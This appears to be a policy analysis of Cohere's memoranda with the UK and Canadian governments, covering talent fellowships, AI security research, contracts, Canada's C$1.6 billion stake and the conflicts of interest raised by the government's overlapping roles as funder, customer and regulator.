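| AI security | Advance the science, best practices and standards of AI security | Research with the UK institute, other public bodies or the wider research community |
| Defence | Exchange good practice; explore ways to support the adoption of AI | Training; "informing the development of policy positions" |

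Cohere made its firmest promise in the part on talent. The science department was planning two fellowship programmes. AI Pioneer would teach AI skills to researchers from other fields, and AI Global would bring AI researchers from abroad to work in the UK. Cohere will give the fellows its latest models and expert support. This is the easiest promise to check, because the fellows will know whether they can use the models. It also costs Cohere little, and researchers who learn on its models may later become customers.

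The other commitments worded with "will" are weaker than they seem. For instance, Cohere and the department "will partner to explore" how AI could help civil servants, which a few meetings would satisfy. Pilots are listed only as something that "may" happen. They could involve the Government Digital Service, which runs the government's main website, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector.

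The possible AI security research with the UK institute covers three subjects: society's resilience to AI risks, the changing capabilities and risks of models, and technical safeguards. Tests of Cohere's own models would fit under the second, but the memorandum does not mention them. Cohere promised access to its models to the fellows but not to the institute.

The defence part is the shortest and vaguest. "Informing the development of policy positions" could mean briefing officials on what language models can do or commenting on a draft policy for buying them. The memorandum does not specify which positions.

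Under its closing terms, the memorandum is voluntary and non-binding. It is also separate from procurement, so it gives Cohere no right to a contract, though the company can still bid for one.

The prime ministers had said that Cohere would expand its presence in the UK. The memorandum contains no figures for jobs or investment and refers only to the company's "ongoing and future commitment to Britain's AI ecosystem".

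### The two Canadian memoranda

Official statements and press reports give only an outline of the Canadian memoranda. According to BetaKit, the June memorandum covers AI expertise for government services, talent and security, as well as the data centres and the work with the Canadian institute. Cohere said its research with the institute would focus on the practical risks of AI and on better security safeguards for models. The company declined to give more detail about its work with Ottawa, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Cohere wants to sell AI tools to the Canadian and British governments*.

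Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the procurement minister, signed the second memorandum on 19 August 2025. Its purpose is to explore uses of AI in the federal public service and to build Canada's ability to use and export the technology. Solomon's spokesperson said the memorandum has no "financial component" and no formal deadlines, according to Global News' *Ottawa taps Canadian tech firm for ideas on using AI*.

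Explaining the export aim, the spokesperson told BetaKit that foreign buyers are more likely to trust a Canadian product if they see that Ottawa is considering it (BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*). The memorandum was therefore partly advertising for Cohere, whether or not any department bought anything.

The two documents overlap. The June memorandum covered safety research and data centres, but Cohere also said that month that it would help to "transform" government operations. The August memorandum most likely expanded on that one subject, this time with the signature of the minister in charge of federal purchasing. BetaKit described it as building on the June memorandum, and Cohere (2025) presented it as a deeper partnership, though the Government of Canada did not mention the June memorandum in its news release. There is no sign that the August memorandum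 replaced the earlier one.

After its agreement with Cohere, the Government of Canada (2025) signed a similar memorandum with Coveo, a Québec company that sells AI-powered search, and published a summary of it.

### Money and contracts from before June 2025

In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) finalised a contribution to Cohere of up to C$240 million for a C$725 million computing project, the first award from a fund for Canadian data centres. This was Canada's largest payment to Cohere before the planned investment, and it was unrelated to the memoranda. Cohere may have to repay part of it, since the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists it as "partially conditionally repayable".

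CoreWeave, an American cloud computing company, is building the data centre, and Cohere will use the public money to buy capacity there. The joint statement, however, referred to Cohere "building" data centres. According to the *Strategic Response Fund* statement from ISED, Canada's industry department, the site is in Cambridge, Ontario, and Cohere is the "anchor tenant", the large customer whose business makes a project viable. In March 2025 the government expected the data centre to open that year. It will add computing power in Canada, though an American company will own much of what the subsidy helps to pay for.

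Cohere had also worked for the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber intelligence agency. *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* (Hemmadi, 2025) cites an October 2024 memo that officials wrote for then prime minister Justin Trudeau before a meeting with Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez. The agency declined to discuss the contract on national security grounds.

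A second memo, from May 2025, describes how the agency uses AI to cope with a growing volume of data and find useful intelligence in it. The memo mentions work with Cohere, but the agency blacked out the details before releasing it (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push*). This work may be part of the "ongoing collaboration" on security and intelligence tools that the prime ministers mentioned a month later.

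### What Canada has bought since

Cohere won its first publicly disclosed federal contract three months after the August memorandum. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, paid C$339,000 for a one-year licence to use Cohere's Command A model in CANChat, the government's internal AI assistant. *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that about 11,500 public servants were using CANChat by February 2026. They can also choose models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

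The industry department then bought North, Cohere's platform for setting up AI agents that search, summarise, draft and carry out routine tasks. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that up to 1,400 of the department's roughly 5,900 employees will get access. Neither side told Hemmadi the price, but CanadaBuys' award notice, *PR22111*, lists it as C$965,790 for a year from 31 March 2026, or about C$690 per person if all 1,400 use it.

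The department awarded this contract without a competition, citing "exclusive rights", presumably because only Cohere can sell North. That doesn't explain why the department needed North rather than another company's product or the rival platform it was developing itself.

Solomon said in December 2025 that the memoranda "are leading toward contracts". The timing of the industry department's purchase of North is consistent with this, but the department might well have bought it anyway. It hosted a full-day demonstration of North in May 2025, before either memorandum existed, and was already using a Cohere model to summarise parliamentary committee meetings.

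Cohere has also found military work through a larger contractor, the French defence company Thales. In October 2026 the two companies announced an AI project to help keep Royal Canadian Navy ships ready for service. The navy placed its order with Thales's Canadian subsidiary, according to WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*.

The two civilian contracts total C$1.3 million, a very small sum for a company that was soon seeking C$7 billion from investors. Cohere probably benefits more from being able to cite the Canadian government as a customer than from the money.

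### Canada as a shareholder

On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. The money is part of a C$7 billion funding round that values the company at C$35.7 billion, according to McIntyre's *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake* (2026). The government has not disclosed the size of its stake, but it will be roughly 4% if Canada invests the full amount on the same terms as other investors.

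The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress. The company's commitments, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), are much more specific than anything known from the memoranda:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
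- Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada, with openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The last commitment is the vaguest. Cohere will "keep working" with the institute to promote safe AI, which implies that they already work together. But Carney's office did not describe any joint project or say whether the institute would test Cohere's models.

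The company is also becoming more European. Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the retailer Lidl, is leading the funding round. It is a major investor in the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, which signed an agreement to merge with Cohere in September 2026, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). Press accounts differ on whether the merger is complete. It was in its "final steps" on the day of Carney's announcement, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026), but four days later The Logic described the companies as having "recently merged". Cohere also bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity company, in October.

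Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, welcomed Cohere's growth but asked why it needed public money. If the terms were good, he argued, pension funds and other private investors should have been willing to invest. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked how much of the company Canadians would own and what would happen if someone bought it. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms.

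Carney says Canada is investing on a "commercial basis" and will share in Cohere's success. According to Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, Solomon sees such stakes as part of a strategy to keep AI companies from leaving the country. Even if both are right about the economics, the deal could still create a problem for AI safety, because the government now has a financial interest in a company whose risks it is supposed to study.

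### The conflict-of-interest argument

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a pro-business policy group, said that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". Many of these roles fall to the industry department, which gave Cohere the C$240 million, bought North, drafts AI legislation and houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. If the institute found a serious fault in a Cohere model, the finding would be bad news for its own department's AI project and for the government's investment. That investment could be 32 times the institute's five-year budget of C$50 million.

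Cohere also lobbies the same officials. Its representatives contacted the federal government 45 times between January and mid-September 2025, including 14 times about procurement, and lobbied the branch of the industry department that drafts legislation. Gomez is registered to lobby on several subjects, including giving AI expertise to the Canadian institute. Cohere has spent about C$1 million on lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and the UK since 2023, according to an Investigative Journalism Foundation report cited by BetaKit.

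A similar argument applies to the UK memorandum, though it is based on the memorandum's text and not on a named critic's comments. Cohere could sell AI to the British government while helping to develop standards for AI security and informing defence policy. A company in that position might favour standards that its own products already meet, perhaps without realising it. For example, Cohere sells software that customers can run on their own computers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks of sending data to computers run by someone else.

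The best reply is that safety institutes need the companies. The UK institute depends on developers to let it test models before release, and it would have little to study if it refused to work with any company that sells to the government. Cohere's engineers also know things about its models that outsiders could not easily discover. These are good reasons for joint research and access to models, but weaker reasons for the line on defence policy, since officials can ask a supplier for technical facts without involving it in forming their positions.

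The memorandum keeps procurement separate, which gives Cohere's competitors some protection because officials cannot treat the memorandum as a reason to choose Cohere. But that clause covers only purchasing. The memorandum does not require Cohere to disclose its advice or to stay out of discussions that affect its sales. Such rules may exist elsewhere in government, and Cohere may never have given the advice on defence, which is described only as something that "might" happen.

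Canada has already had to deal with a personal conflict of interest. In September 2026 Carney chose Patrick Pichette, a former finance chief of Google, to lead Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency meant to speed up the government's use of AI and support Canadian technology companies through its purchasing. *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1 a year* (Morrison, 2026) reports that Pichette had been on Cohere's board since 2025 and left it that month. He had also worked for Inovia Capital, an investor in Cohere, and had once urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion.

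Conservative MPs questioned Pichette about this on 19 November. McIntyre (2026) reports in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* that Pichette knew about the investment talks before he took the job. He told the MPs that he had not been in contact with Cohere since leaving its board and that the agency's chief operating officer would handle any decisions about the company. His Inovia investments were to go "in the coming weeks" into a blind trust, in which a trustee manages assets without telling their owner about purchases or sales.

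These precautions are sensible, but the trust was still not in place two months after his appointment. The head of an agency that promotes Canadian AI will also find it hard to stay out of every decision that affects Canada's best-known AI company.

Independent testing would address the safety part of the problem more directly. In November 2026 Canada and Cohere endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security, under which companies agree to allow some independent tests of their models. It is unclear how anyone will enforce this, and the UK was not among the six governments that had signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Even so, the UK institute would be a good choice to test Cohere's models, because it has far more experience with such tests than the Canadian institute and the British government was not among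 the investors named in Cohere's latest funding round.
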